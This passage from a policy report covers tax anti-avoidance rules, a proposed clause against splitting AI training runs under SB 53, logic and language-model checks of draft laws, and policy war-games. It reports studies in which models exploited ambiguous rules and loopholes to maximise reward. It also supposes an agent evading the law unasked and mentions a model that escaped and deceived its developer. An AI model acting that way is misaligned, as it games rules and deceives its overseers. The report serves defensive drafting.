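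The word "relevant" is now in dispute. A 2017 tax law created a deduction for certain foreign dividends and a tax on certain foreign income, but the two took effect at different times. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* (2026) explains that Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, planned a transaction to exploit the gap. In April 2026, a federal appeals court denied the company a $2.4 billion deduction and imposed a 40 percent penalty, according to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026). The majority held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code for a benefit Congress did not intend.

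The dissenting judge replied that the gain was real and that the company had merely chosen when to realise it. Fenwick's *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* reports that she also did not think it was the court's job to fix Congress's drafting errors. In August, the full court refused to rehear the case, though three judges voted to do so.

### General and targeted rules

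A general anti-avoidance rule puts a standard of this kind into statute and applies it across many taxes. The UK adopted one in 2013. To use it, HMRC, the British tax authority, must show that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement and that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax provisions concerned. Contrived steps and the use of a known shortcoming in the law count towards abuse.

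Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. HMRC wins only if nobody could reasonably hold that the arrangement was reasonable, so the taxpayer wins if sensible advisers disagree, even if the judge thinks the arrangement was unreasonable.

HMRC must also consult an advisory panel of outside experts. It can act against the panel's opinion, but a court has to take that opinion into account. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that had rewarded employees with gold bullion, which they promptly sold for cash. The panel did not consider this a reasonable course of action. When HMRC wins, it makes a "just and reasonable" adjustment, such as taxing the gold as ordinary pay.

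A targeted anti-avoidance rule applies a purpose test to a single provision. For example, British companies can normally deduct the interest on a loan, but not any part attributable to a main purpose of gaining a tax advantage. The investment company BlackRock financed part of a 2009 takeover with a $4 billion loan between two companies in its own group. The takeover was genuine, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal refused the whole interest deduction because of the loan's tax purpose. A targeted rule is easier for HMRC to use because it doesn't have to meet the double reasonableness test, but the rule protects only the provision it is attached to.

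There is little evidence on how much general anti-avoidance rules reduce tax avoidance. In *The general anti-avoidance rule*, Cowx and Kerr (2020) described their comparison of countries as an initial investigation of a previously unstudied effect.

### Making promoters disclose

An authority cannot challenge a scheme it doesn't know about. Since 2004, the UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS) has required promoters to describe any scheme with certain "hallmarks" to the tax authority, HMRC, within five days of first marketing it. One hallmark is that a promoter could charge a premium fee for the scheme. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which every user must put on their tax return. When the promoter Hyrax Resourcing failed to disclose a scheme that paid people in loans, HMRC took it to court and obtained the names and addresses of more than 1,000 users.

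In the United States, taxpayers must report transactions that the IRS has listed as avoidance and any that are "substantially similar", so a small redesign doesn't remove the duty. According to Freeman Law's *What are Tax Shelter Penalties?*, the penalty for not reporting is generally 75 percent of the tax saved. A similar EU directive from 2018, known as DAC6, requires advisers to report certain cross-border arrangements within 30 days, and national authorities share the reports. Some of the features that trigger reporting, which the directive calls hallmarks, count only if a tax advantage is a main benefit of the arrangement. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim that the directive's terms were too vague.

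The British figures are the most detailed, but they are easy to misread. HMRC's *Section 7* (2020) reports that promoters disclosed 607 schemes in 2005–06, 129 in 2011–12, 9 in 2014–15 and 16 in 2018–19. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance* cites a fall of over 95 percent as a sign that the market for avoidance has shrunk.

HMRC attributes the later part of the fall to promoters not disclosing their schemes. From 2014, HMRC could demand that users of a disclosed scheme pay the disputed tax before a court had ruled, which gave promoters a strong reason not to disclose. New disclosures of the loan schemes fell to zero, while about as many people as before kept using them. Promoters had disclosed only 113 of about 250 such schemes. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* reports that HMRC identified between 23,000 and 25,000 people a year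 using avoidance schemes from 2013–14 to 2016–17. ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary* puts the number at about 31,000 in 2020–21, though HMRC's ability to find users had also changed.

The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance tackling marketed avoidance schemes* credited the regime with reducing the opportunities for avoidance, but found little evidence of progress in preventing the sale of highly contrived schemes. Tax lost to schemes sold mainly to individuals has also trended downwards since 2013, though other measures, including the advance payments, probably contributed. The loss was about £0.4 billion in 2020–21, when HMRC collected £608.8 billion, according to HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)*.

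Penalties deter promoters only if they exceed the fees. In 1998, a KPMG tax partner calculated that an average sale of the OPIS tax shelter would bring in $360,000 in fees, against a maximum penalty of $31,000 for not registering it. KPMG did not register it. Seven years later, KPMG's settlement included $100 million in fines for failing to register its shelters, but few promoters have as much to lose. TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) judged that HMRC was unlikely to collect a £1 million penalty it had charged one promoter.

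### A standard or more rules

Legislators can respond to each shelter with another rule, or they can adopt a standard that covers shelters nobody has invented yet. The legal scholar David Weisbach argued in the 1990s that the standard takes less work, because it lets the ordinary rules stay simple. Lawmakers usually needn't write rules for rare events, because a court can deal with the few that occur. In tax, however, a rare transaction becomes common as soon as a rule taxes it too lightly. Loans at twice the market rate, for example, were rare until KPMG used them in a tax shelter. A system that relies on rules alone therefore has to anticipate every strange transaction, which makes it enormously complex.

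Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, added a way to measure the doctrines' benefit, by how much taxable income falls when tax rates rise. When avoidance is harder, taxable income falls less, and raising the same revenue wastes less effort. He conceded that the doctrines cannot identify avoidance perfectly, so taxpayers change their behaviour to escape them. For instance, they might add a little real risk to a shelter so that it resembles an investment, as with the currency bets in BLIPS.

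The main objection rests on legal certainty and the rule of law: people should be able to know what the law requires before they act, and a court that denies a benefit the text grants is arguably making tax law in the legislature's place. Business groups that supported Liberty Global argued that the ruling gives the IRS a blank check to challenge routine transactions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. O'Reilly's *Economics and Economic Substance* argues that the economic substance test has no basis in economics and appears to have been reverse-engineered to pick out transactions people already disliked.

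This reply is stronger against Liberty Global's penalty than against the loss of its deduction. A company that exploits an obvious drafting error can't complain much if it has to pay the tax Congress meant it to pay, but a 40 percent penalty for misjudging a test on which judges disagree is harder to defend. The British rule answers much of the objection because its double reasonableness test protects anyone with a respectable argument, though it also lets some avoidance through.

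### An anti-avoidance clause for a compute threshold

A rule of this kind could close the gap in California's SB 53 that lets two companies split a training run, one using 9 × 10^25 operations and the other 2 × 10^25, without either becoming a frontier developer. A clause modelled on the British rule might read:

> 1. This section applies to an arrangement if
>    (a) the operations used to produce a model exceed the threshold, whoever performed them, but the arrangement leaves no developer with the duties that this Act attaches to such a model;
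>    (b) escaping those duties was a main purpose of the arrangement; and
>    (c) the arrangement cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action, given the purpose of this Act.
> 2. The regulator may treat the participants as a single developer that performed all the operations.
> 3. Before doing so, the regulator must obtain the opinion of an independent panel of engineers and lawyers, which has 30 days to give it.
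> 4. Participants who know, or could reasonably find out, that an arrangement meets paragraph 1(a) must notify the regulator 60 days before releasing the model, whatever their purpose.

Suppose the two companies have the same owner and the same engineers, the sale price was one dollar, and nobody can give a technical reason for stopping at 9 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so condition (a) holds, and the other facts are good evidence for (b) and (c). The regulator can treat the companies as one frontier developer. If the buyer is instead an unrelated start-up that paid the market price for a base model to build a medical assistant, condition (b) fails, and the start-up only has to send a notice.

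Now suppose a developer finds a better training method and needs only 8 × 10^25 operations for a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^26. At the chip price used earlier, this saves about $56 million. Condition (a) fails because the total is below the threshold, so the regulator never has to examine the developer's motives. This is why (a) counts operations that someone performed. An efficiency gain reduces that number, whereas a split only divides it between companies. If (a) covered any model that "would otherwise have exceeded" the threshold, the regulator could investigate an honest engineering improvement because a planning document mentioned SB 53.

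The clause still covers both too much and too little. It leaves out the efficient model, which may be just as dangerous as the larger one it replaced. No anti-avoidance rule can correct this, because nobody was avoiding the clause.

The clause would also miss some deliberate avoidance. Suppose a seller stops training a model at 9 × 10^25 operations because base models without legal duties fetch a higher price. The seller wants to escape the law, but the buyer has an ordinary commercial reason for the purchase, and reasonable panel members might disagree about the whole arrangement. Under (c), that disagreement protects both companies. Deleting (c) would catch the seller, but it would also endanger the start-up if its lawyer had listed "no SB 53 duties" among the attractions of the purchase, and companies would soon learn not to record such motives.

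### Where AI differs from tax

Tax authorities test their doctrines on thousands of taxpayers, and advisers learn more about the limits from each ruling. But SB 53 covers so few companies that a vague standard could stay vague for years. A developer's own lawyers can also design a scheme just for it, without a promoter, so a disclosure duty modelled on DOTAS would have to fall on the developer. With so few companies, though, a regulator could know each one well and rule on planned arrangements in advance.

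AI law also has no equivalent of a tax return. HMRC can match a scheme number to a person because everyone involved has to file something every year. SB 53 doesn't require developers to file a yearly account of their training runs, the models they bought and the compute behind each. Without one, a regulator would learn of a split training run only if somebody reported it. The notice in paragraph 4 of the clause would help, but a penalty like SB 53's maximum of $1 million would do little to deter a company from ignoring it when 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. Tax penalties can rise with the tax saved. An AI regulator has no equivalent sum, so it might have to base penalties on the cost of the training run.

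The largest difference is timing. The IRS recovered most of its money from the Son of Boss investors about five years late, with interest, so the Treasury lost little by waiting. A regulator who proves after five years that two companies split a training run cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo an attack that the model made possible. Regulators therefore have to apply an anti-avoidance rule for AI mostly before release, when they know least about what the model can do.

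## Checking a draft with formal logic and language models

An anti-avoidance rule starts to work only after a loophole has become law. Drafting offices, which write bills for governments and legislatures, try to prevent or find errors before then. They define each important term once and use it in the same sense throughout. A second drafter, often with software, looks for broken cross-references and undefined terms. Explanatory notes sometimes include worked examples, such as the tax an imaginary couple would owe, which show whether a formula gives a sensible result. Some draft bills also go through pre-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee hears from experts and affected groups before the legislature takes up the bill.

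These checks catch slips and contradictions within one text. They are worse at catching hostile uses, because drafters choose the worked examples and tend to pick cases they already had in mind. They can also miss gaps that appear only when two texts are read together. Section 44(i) of Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members discovered that another country's law made them citizens there, and the deputy prime minister lost his seat. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) estimates that the disruption to government lasted about 18 months. A consistency check of the constitution would not have found the problem, because it depended partly on foreign citizenship laws.

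### Statutes as computer programs

A computer can check far more cases than a drafter can imagine, but someone must first translate the text into a program. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated parts of the 1981 act that defines British citizenship into Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of facts and if-then rules. They chose the act because it consists largely of definitions. Under its main rule, a person born in the UK after the act took effect is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. Given the facts about a person, Prolog works backwards through the rules and reports whether it can prove citizenship.

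Exceptions are harder because Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, which lawmakers do not always intend. For example, the act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK meets the conditions "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents turn up later and are tourists, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the child met the conditions.

Catala, a programming language for legislation, handles exceptions with default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception with higher priority applies. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021, *Catala*) designed it so that each paragraph of a statute has its own piece of code, which a lawyer can check against the paragraph. If two exceptions of equal rank apply to the same case, the program stops and reports a conflict. If no rule applies, it reports that the result is empty. A drafter would want to know about both.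 When Merigoux and colleagues translated the rules on French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's own program for calculating them, though not an error in the law itself.

Once a statute has been written as code, a computer can also generate test cases. It runs the program on one invented person and records which conditions that person met. It then tries to invent another person for whom one of those conditions would come out differently, and repeats this until it has tried every branch it can reach. Officials then check whether each case has the outcome they wanted.

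Language models can do some of the translation. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used a known inconsistency in the US tax code as a test. OpenAI's GPT-4o found it with only one of three prompting methods. The model was more useful for turning the statute into Prolog rules, which then detected the inconsistency reliably. The method works only if the translation is right, so a lawyer still has to check the rules.

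### SB 53's incident definition in five lines

SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" is short enough to translate by hand. The first four lines below simplify the text in AGORA's copy of the law:

```
incident if weights_stolen and injury
incident if catastrophe
incident if loss_of_control and injury
incident if deceives_developer and not deception_test and raises_catastrophic_risk

serious if weights_stolen or loss_of_control
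```

Here "injury" means a death or bodily injury that the theft or loss of control caused, and "catastrophe" means harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately. The last line is a reviewer's statement of what the law ought to cover and is not in the law itself. Without such a line, the computer has nothing to compare the definition with.

The reviewer now asks for every case that is serious but not an incident. The seven yes-or-no facts can combine in 128 ways, of which 96 are serious. The definition misses 21 of these, none of which involves an injury or a catastrophe. In the simplest one, "loss_of_control" is true and every other fact is false, meaning a model has escaped but hurt nobody. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was roughly such a case.

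Another of the 21 cases is closer to what investigators later found. In it, the model also deceives its developer outside a test for deception, but this doesn't raise catastrophic risk. If the reviewer changes that last fact, the case becomes an incident. The dispute over the faked activity logs therefore depends mainly on whether the deception raised catastrophic risk.

The reviewer can rerun the query after every amendment. Deleting "and injury" from the first line reduces the number of missed cases from 21 to 7. When legislators added that condition, rerunning a saved query would have shown them the effect within seconds.

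Code also makes the drafter decide where the brackets go. In the lines above, the exception for evaluations clearly applies only to the fourth line. Ordinary English is often ambiguous about this, which makes it easy to exploit. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models invented tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which have two readings. They swapped the tax rates to see whether a model would switch to whichever reading was cheaper for its client. Some of the stronger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to do so.

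### What the code cannot settle

The computer cannot work out whether "raises_catastrophic_risk" is true, because a person has to decide what counts as a "materially increased" risk, or as "meaningful human oversight" in the definition of catastrophic risk. Drafters can replace such a term with a number, but companies can then stay just below it. Or they can keep the term and run the query twice, once with it true and once with it false. Lawyers will argue about the cases whose result changes.

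The coder must also pick a reading for the "catastrophe" line, or test both, because the law's wording leaves it unclear whether an attack with only 40 victims counts. Changes to numbers are much easier to code. An early California State Assembly analysis described catastrophic risk as more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and the final law covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A coder could make most of that change by editing one line.

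The query also finds only gaps that involve the listed facts. The five lines don't mention a model below the compute threshold or a model that lies to an outside auditor, so the computer will not report either gap unless someone thinks of it first and adds the relevant facts.

### Searching for schemes with several steps

An incident definition applies to one event at a time, but many loopholes need a sequence of transactions, as the BLIPS tax shelter did. Researchers at MIT and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, built a program called STEALTH to search for such sequences. It dealt with partnerships and similar entities, through which taxpayers underreported more than $91 billion of income a year between 2006 and 2009, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL (*Tax evading corporations watch out our AI knows what you're doing*).

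STEALTH grew out of an evolutionary algorithm by Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues. The researchers give the program some taxpayers, some types of asset and the rules for exchanging assets. The program generates schemes, which are sequences of transactions, and calculates how much tax each one saves. It then keeps the best and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. STEALTH also evolves audit policies, which assign points to features an auditor can observe. It selects for schemes that save tax without attracting many points, and for policies that assign many points to abusive schemes.

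Tax schemes and audit policies have to evolve together because a fixed audit policy soon goes out of date. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) note in *Detecting tax evasion* that when authorities eliminate one scheme, another, possibly more profitable, takes its place. Their program can explore what the next scheme might look like, to give authorities an early warning.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, looked for loopholes using the principle that companies doing the same business in the same countries should keep about the same profit after tax, however they arrange their subsidiaries. They coded a selection of American, European and Bermudan rules in Prolog and had a program create subsidiaries, license a patent among them and transfer it. They then ranked the resulting plans by profit after tax. Profit should have been nearly equal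 across the ranking, but it changed in sharp steps. The most profitable group of plans relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law that are part of a real avoidance scheme called the "Dutch sandwich".

The same test would work on a compute threshold. If two companies split a training run so that neither is a frontier developer under SB 53, the model is the same as if one company had trained it, but the duties are different. A search program whose possible actions include "train", "sell" and "distil" should find this split without being told to look for it. Nobody appears to have built such a program for an AI law.

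A search also needs a good measure of success. In *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), AI agents play opposing sides in a simulated lawsuit with coded rules. The agents found sequences of individually valid document requests that ran up the opponent's costs. However, the score meant to identify exploitative play flagged at least 95 percent of games for every type of agent, including one that followed a few hand-written rules, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which tactics to worry about.

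### Shelter Check

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would read legal texts directly, because coding all of tax law by hand would be too expensive. Congressional staff would run a tax bill through it before a vote, and judges could do the same with a draft opinion. In a 1998 case, an American appeals court tried to make sure it was not approving "some sort of exotic tax shelter", but its two-paragraph check covered only a few scenarios.

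One of their examples shows how a rule that normally hurts taxpayers can also help them. In 1974 the IRS ruled that when a corporation swaps its own new shares for shares in another company, the shares it receives count as having cost nothing. This normally raises the corporation's tax, because a lower cost means a larger taxable gain when it sells the shares. But another section of the tax code taxed American companies when their foreign subsidiaries bought US property, based on the property's cost. The accounting firm PwC combined the two rules so that clients could bring foreign cash home and report a purchase cost of zero. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. Blair-Stanek and colleagues believe that Shelter Check could have flagged the combination in 1974.

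Checking a draft is much less work than searching existing law. Suppose there are 100,000 statutes, rulings and cases, and each tax scheme combines two of them. A new ruling adds 100,000 pairs to check, compared with about 5 billion pairs among the existing texts. Blair-Stanek and colleagues would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a scheme, because tax lawyers are good at judging whether a strategy is plausible but bad at foreseeing new ones.

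### How well language models find loopholes

The technology for Shelter Check did not exist in 2022. Since then, several groups have tested language models on different parts of the job.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed 36 known American tax strategies. They gave models the legal texts, a taxpayer's situation and a goal, and asked for a strategy. They also showed models deliberately broken versions of the strategies. Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers plant serious flaws in existing statutes, then told models to review the text for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, altered more than 7,500 contracts and asked models whether a contract contained a discrepancy.

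In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to score as many points as possible under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes.

| Experiment | Best result | False alarms | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
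| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | o1-preview wrote a fully working strategy in 11 of 36 cases | Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 of 36 broken strategies viable; o3 called 12 viable | A tax expert graded the strategies |
| Sadler and Sherburn | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10 percent, with a margin of error of 13.5 points | Not reported | Lawyers planted the flaws and graded 25 answers |
| Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92 percent of altered contracts in one collection | About half of its flags were wrong | A legal expert confirmed the types of flaw |
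| Liu and colleagues | The trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes | 9 percent of its strategies matched no known loophole | Annotators checked samples of the automatic grading |

None of these experiments gave lawyers the same task under the same conditions. Sadler and Sherburn judge that the models did much worse than legal experts would, but they did not measure the difference.

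The accuracy, precision and detection rates published for the contract test together imply that Gemini also flagged about 95 percent of the unaltered contracts, so a flag was almost no evidence that a contract had been altered. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), an audit of Greek legislation, describes errors that a drafting office should expect. The audit's model sometimes flagged standard wording, such as "as more specifically defined", for being vague, and it may mistake a delayed starting date for a contradiction.

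The low scores that Sadler and Sherburn report probably understate how well models can find flaws. They accepted only one answer per puzzle, so a model that found a different real flaw got no credit. The models they tested also all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

The 61 percent in Liu and colleagues' experiment is probably too high. The loopholes are public, so the model may have read about them before the experiment. Drawing many answers from the same model without further training already found 54 percent. On 20 invented sets of rules with planted loopholes, the trained model found 52 percent, no more than the best method without training. The automatic grader could also give a broad answer a lot of credit. For example, it matched a single strategy for buying cheap airline tickets to nine of ten known amendments.

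Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that o1-preview invented what appears to be a new tax strategy. A taxpayer becomes the largest participant in a common trust fund, a pooled investment run by a bank. The fund makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. It closes the losing bet first and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. The other participants then put in more money, which increases their share, and the fund closes the winning bet and passes most of the gain to them. The tax expert gave this strategy full marks. In a later article, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same three researchers called it "probably a loser in court" but still a warning about what AI could do to tax revenue. Full marks from an expert therefore don't mean that a strategy would survive a lawsuit.

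Researchers have tested very little of this on AI safety law. Sadler and Sherburn's puzzles cover fields such as food safety, telecommunications and copyright, and Liu and colleagues' rules come from fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration, so the results may not carry over. In tax law, a search program can use the money owed as a score, but AI safety law has no equivalent. On the other hand, SB 53 is short enough to fit in a single prompt, whereas Sadler and Sherburn had to abridge their statutes.

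### A procedure for a drafting office

The experiments suggest using models to propose loopholes and people to judge them. A small office could proceed as follows:

1. Give the model the whole draft, any official guidance and a short statement of the rule's purpose. Explain that the review is official, since Liu and colleagues found that models often refuse a direct request for loopholes.
2. Assign one role and one clause at a time. For example, the model could be counsel to a company that has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell it, and the clause could be SB 53's definition of a frontier developer.
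3. For each finding, require the exact words it relies on, the steps the company would take and the duty it would escape. Search the draft for the quoted words, and discard the finding if they aren't there.
4. Give each finding to a different model and ask which words in the draft or in other laws would block the route. Suppose the first model suggests leaving fine-tuning out of the compute total. The second should answer that SB 53 counts "any subsequent fine-tuning".
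5. Have a lawyer try to refute the findings that survive, along with a sample of those that the second model rejected.
6. Enter the results in the review's log.

The second model should differ from the first because models are poor judges of their own work. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model recognised only 37 percent of its own loopholes as exploitative. In step 4, it is better to ask for the words that defeat a strategy, because Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that models tend to agree when asked whether a strategy is viable. The lawyer's sample protects against the opposite error, in which the second model rejects real loopholes.

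An office can test the procedure before relying on it. A lawyer who is not running the review plants ten flaws in a copy of the draft, such as by deleting "sole" from a research exemption or "affiliates" from a revenue threshold. The office then runs the procedure on the original and the altered copy. The share of planted flaws it finds is a rough estimate of the share of real ones it would catch, and the number of false findings in the original shows how much review time it would waste.

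### Companies have the same tools

A regulated company can follow the same steps, and an AI developer may be able to use a stronger model than any it has released. In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues feared that a large accounting firm would build Shelter Check first and use it quietly for its clients. They proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy found with AI tools unavailable to the public. They have since kept 31 of their 36 reconstructed strategies private, while sharing all of them with researchers at the IRS.

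A similar duty could require AI developers to report loopholes they find with unreleased models. It would be hard to enforce, because a lawyer can always claim to have had the idea unaided. Drafters have the advantage of going first and only have to check the new text, but they have to find every loophole because a company needs just one.

A company might also use a loophole that nobody there was looking for. Liu and colleagues' model found its loopholes while pursuing a high score. If a developer told an AI agent to plan training runs at the lowest total cost, including compliance costs, the agent might split a run between two companies even though nobody had asked it to avoid the law.

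## War-gaming and trial runs before adoption

In a war game, people play the company, its rivals and the regulator, and act out what each would do under the draft. A lawyer or a language model that searches a draft for loopholes usually assumes that only the company will change its behavior. Once a law takes effect, the others react too. A rival copies the company's workaround or complains about it, the regulator decides which complaints its staff have time for, and the company changes its plans in response.

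Suppose a draft law waives the penalty for a late report if the developer files it before the regulator asks. In a war game, the team playing the company may hold back every report until a rival's accident makes an inquiry likely, then file just before the regulator asks. Someone reading the draft could miss this because the waiver looks like a sensible amnesty. A regulator with four investigators and forty complaints will also leave some duties unenforced, and the company's players will soon notice which ones.

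### How to run a game on a draft rule

The organisers should choose a question that players can answer in a day, such as "Can a company delay reporting a serious incident without breaking this clause?" They will find candidates in the log from a desk review. The best questions are about clauses whose effect depends on how several parties respond. A compute threshold that a reviewer can test with arithmetic rarely needs a game.

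Twelve people are enough:

| Role | People | Goal | Budget for each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2 | Release its model on time and at low cost | 10 points of money |
| Firm's lawyers | 2 | Keep the firm from paying a penalty | Each opinion costs the firm 1 point |
| Rival | 2 | Win the firm's customers | 10 points of money |
| Regulator | 2 | Prevent the harm named in the rule's purpose | A fixed number of investigations |
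| Drafters | 2 | Repair the text between rounds | 20 minutes |
| Umpire | 1 | Decide what each move achieves | None |
| Note-taker | 1 | Record every move | None |

The firm's goal should be commercial, because players with a launch date and a limited budget will comply when compliance is cheaper. Lawyers who recently left a company are probably the best choice for the legal team. Current company lawyers know more, but they have a reason to withhold their best ideas, and they would take the other players' ideas back to their companies.

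Each round can stand for three months. The teams write down their moves at the same time, and the umpire reveals only what outsiders would see. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe a similar procedure in Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI. Its teams commit to their actions without knowing the others' choices and can keep some actions secret. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so it has to prioritize.

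For every move, the note-taker records the clause and exact words the player relied on, the move's cost, and the umpire's ruling and reasoning. If a player can't point to any words that permit a move, the umpire treats it as evasion and rolls dice to decide whether the regulator discovers it. Between rounds, the drafters may change the text but may not explain what they meant by it, because companies will have only the text.

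Four one-hour rounds, three breaks for amendments and an hour of discussion fill a working day. The players also need half a day to read the draft, and the organisers perhaps two weeks to prepare. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe smaller and larger formats. In a decision game, participants answer questions about a situation for one or two hours, usually without an umpire. A full-scale war game can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

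### An invented game on a reporting duty

The following game is invented, as are its two companies, Alder and Birch. The draft has three clauses, the first of which borrows its deadline from New York's RAISE Act:

> 1. A developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred.
> 2. The regulator must review every report, in order of arrival.
> 3. Every three months, the regulator must publish the number of reports from each developer.

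The regulator has four investigators, who can each finish three reviews in a round.

| Round | Player | Move | Words used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Its model breaks into a customer's server. On legal advice, the engineers investigate for months without writing down a conclusion | "reasonable belief" (clause 1) | Alder argues that no report is due |
| 1 | Birch | Reports a similar incident after two days | Clause 1 | The published count is Birch 1, Alder 0, and Birch loses a customer |
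| 2 | Birch | Reports 40 events, most of them trivial, and advertises the number as a sign of openness | "serious incident" (clause 1), "number of reports" (clause 3) | The count no longer says anything about safety |
| 2 | Alder | Files its own report at the end of the same week | "reasonable belief" (clause 1) | The report is last in a queue of 41 |
| 2 | Regulator | Starts with Birch's reports | "in order of arrival" (clause 2) | It finishes 12 reviews |

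At 12 reviews a round, the regulator would reach Alder's report more than nine months after receiving it. A desk reviewer would probably have questioned "reasonable belief". It is harder to foresee from the text that publishing the counts would lead an honest company to flood the regulator with reports, or that the duty to review every report in order would then delay the most serious one.

After the second round, the drafters replace all three clauses:

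> 1. A developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours after any employee or contractor learns of facts that suggest a serious incident, and send a full report within 30 days.
> 2. The regulator must review the most serious reports first.
> 3. Every three months, the regulator must publish the serious incidents it has confirmed and name any developer that reported one late.

In round 3, Alder stops keeping detailed logs of its tests. Nobody there learns of any suspicious facts, so the 72 hours never begin. Birch does the same to save money. The regulator receives no reports and can't tell whether the models are behaving well. The drafters respond with a fourth clause:

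> 4. A developer must log every test in which a model can run code or use a network, keep the logs for a year, and let the regulator inspect a sample.

In round 4, the regulator gives up two of its 12 reviews to inspect logs and finds an incident that Alder had missed. Birch objects to the cost of storage, which the note-taker records as a question for the economists. If the game had stopped at the first amendment, the drafters would have adopted a text that rewarded companies for not looking for incidents.

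### Exercises that explore scenarios

The best-known AI exercises do not test a draft law. In the usual version of Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Company teams tended to stress safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Government teams reacted slowly, and deception was common even when the teams had agreed to slow down. A drafter could take this as a reason to distrust clauses that rely on a company's own statements, but the game can't show which wording would fail.

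The American think tank RAND has run a larger series called "Day After AGI", about crises involving AI as capable as people at most tasks. Girven, of RAND, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that participants discuss a national security crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. A later report with the same main title (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players work out how the United States should respond, which may reveal that the government lacks a power it needs, but they don't play a company's lawyers looking for a way around a clause.

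Governments have held such exercises too. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, co-hosted a full day of scenarios in spring 2025 with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and recommends further planning.

### Trials that test a text

Meta's Open Loop programme came closer to testing a law. In June and July 2022, it tried out parts of the proposed EU AI Act with two Estonian ministries and Malta's digital regulator (Andrade and Zarra, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Open Loop reports that 62 participants from more than 50 companies commented on whether selected articles were clear and feasible. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the main findings were that companies could not always tell which role the Act gave them and that they needed more guidance on managing risks and data.

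The finding about roles matters for loopholes because a company that could plausibly be either a "provider" or a "user" can choose the role with fewer duties. But the trial looked for burdens and unclear wording. A participant who noticed a profitable gap had no reason to mention it, and Meta, which ran the programme, is subject to the Act. In later material, Open Loop urges Europe to abandon a "zero-risk" model of enforcement. Meta's interest doesn't make the complaints about clarity wrong, but a legislature should not treat this kind of trial as a search for ways to avoid the law.

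Regulators can also test rules in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a company develops or tries out a product with a regulator's advice. The AI Act requires every member state to provide access to one, and a second part of the Open Loop programme assessed how attractive and effective sandboxes would be, according to Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The national authorities must report each year on what they learn, including any recommendations for revising the Act. A sandbox can reveal that a definition doesn't fit a real product, but it is unlikely to reveal much avoidance, since a company that hopes to escape a duty has little reason to invite the regulator in. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are also safe from fines under the Act, which removes much of the pressure to look for loopholes.

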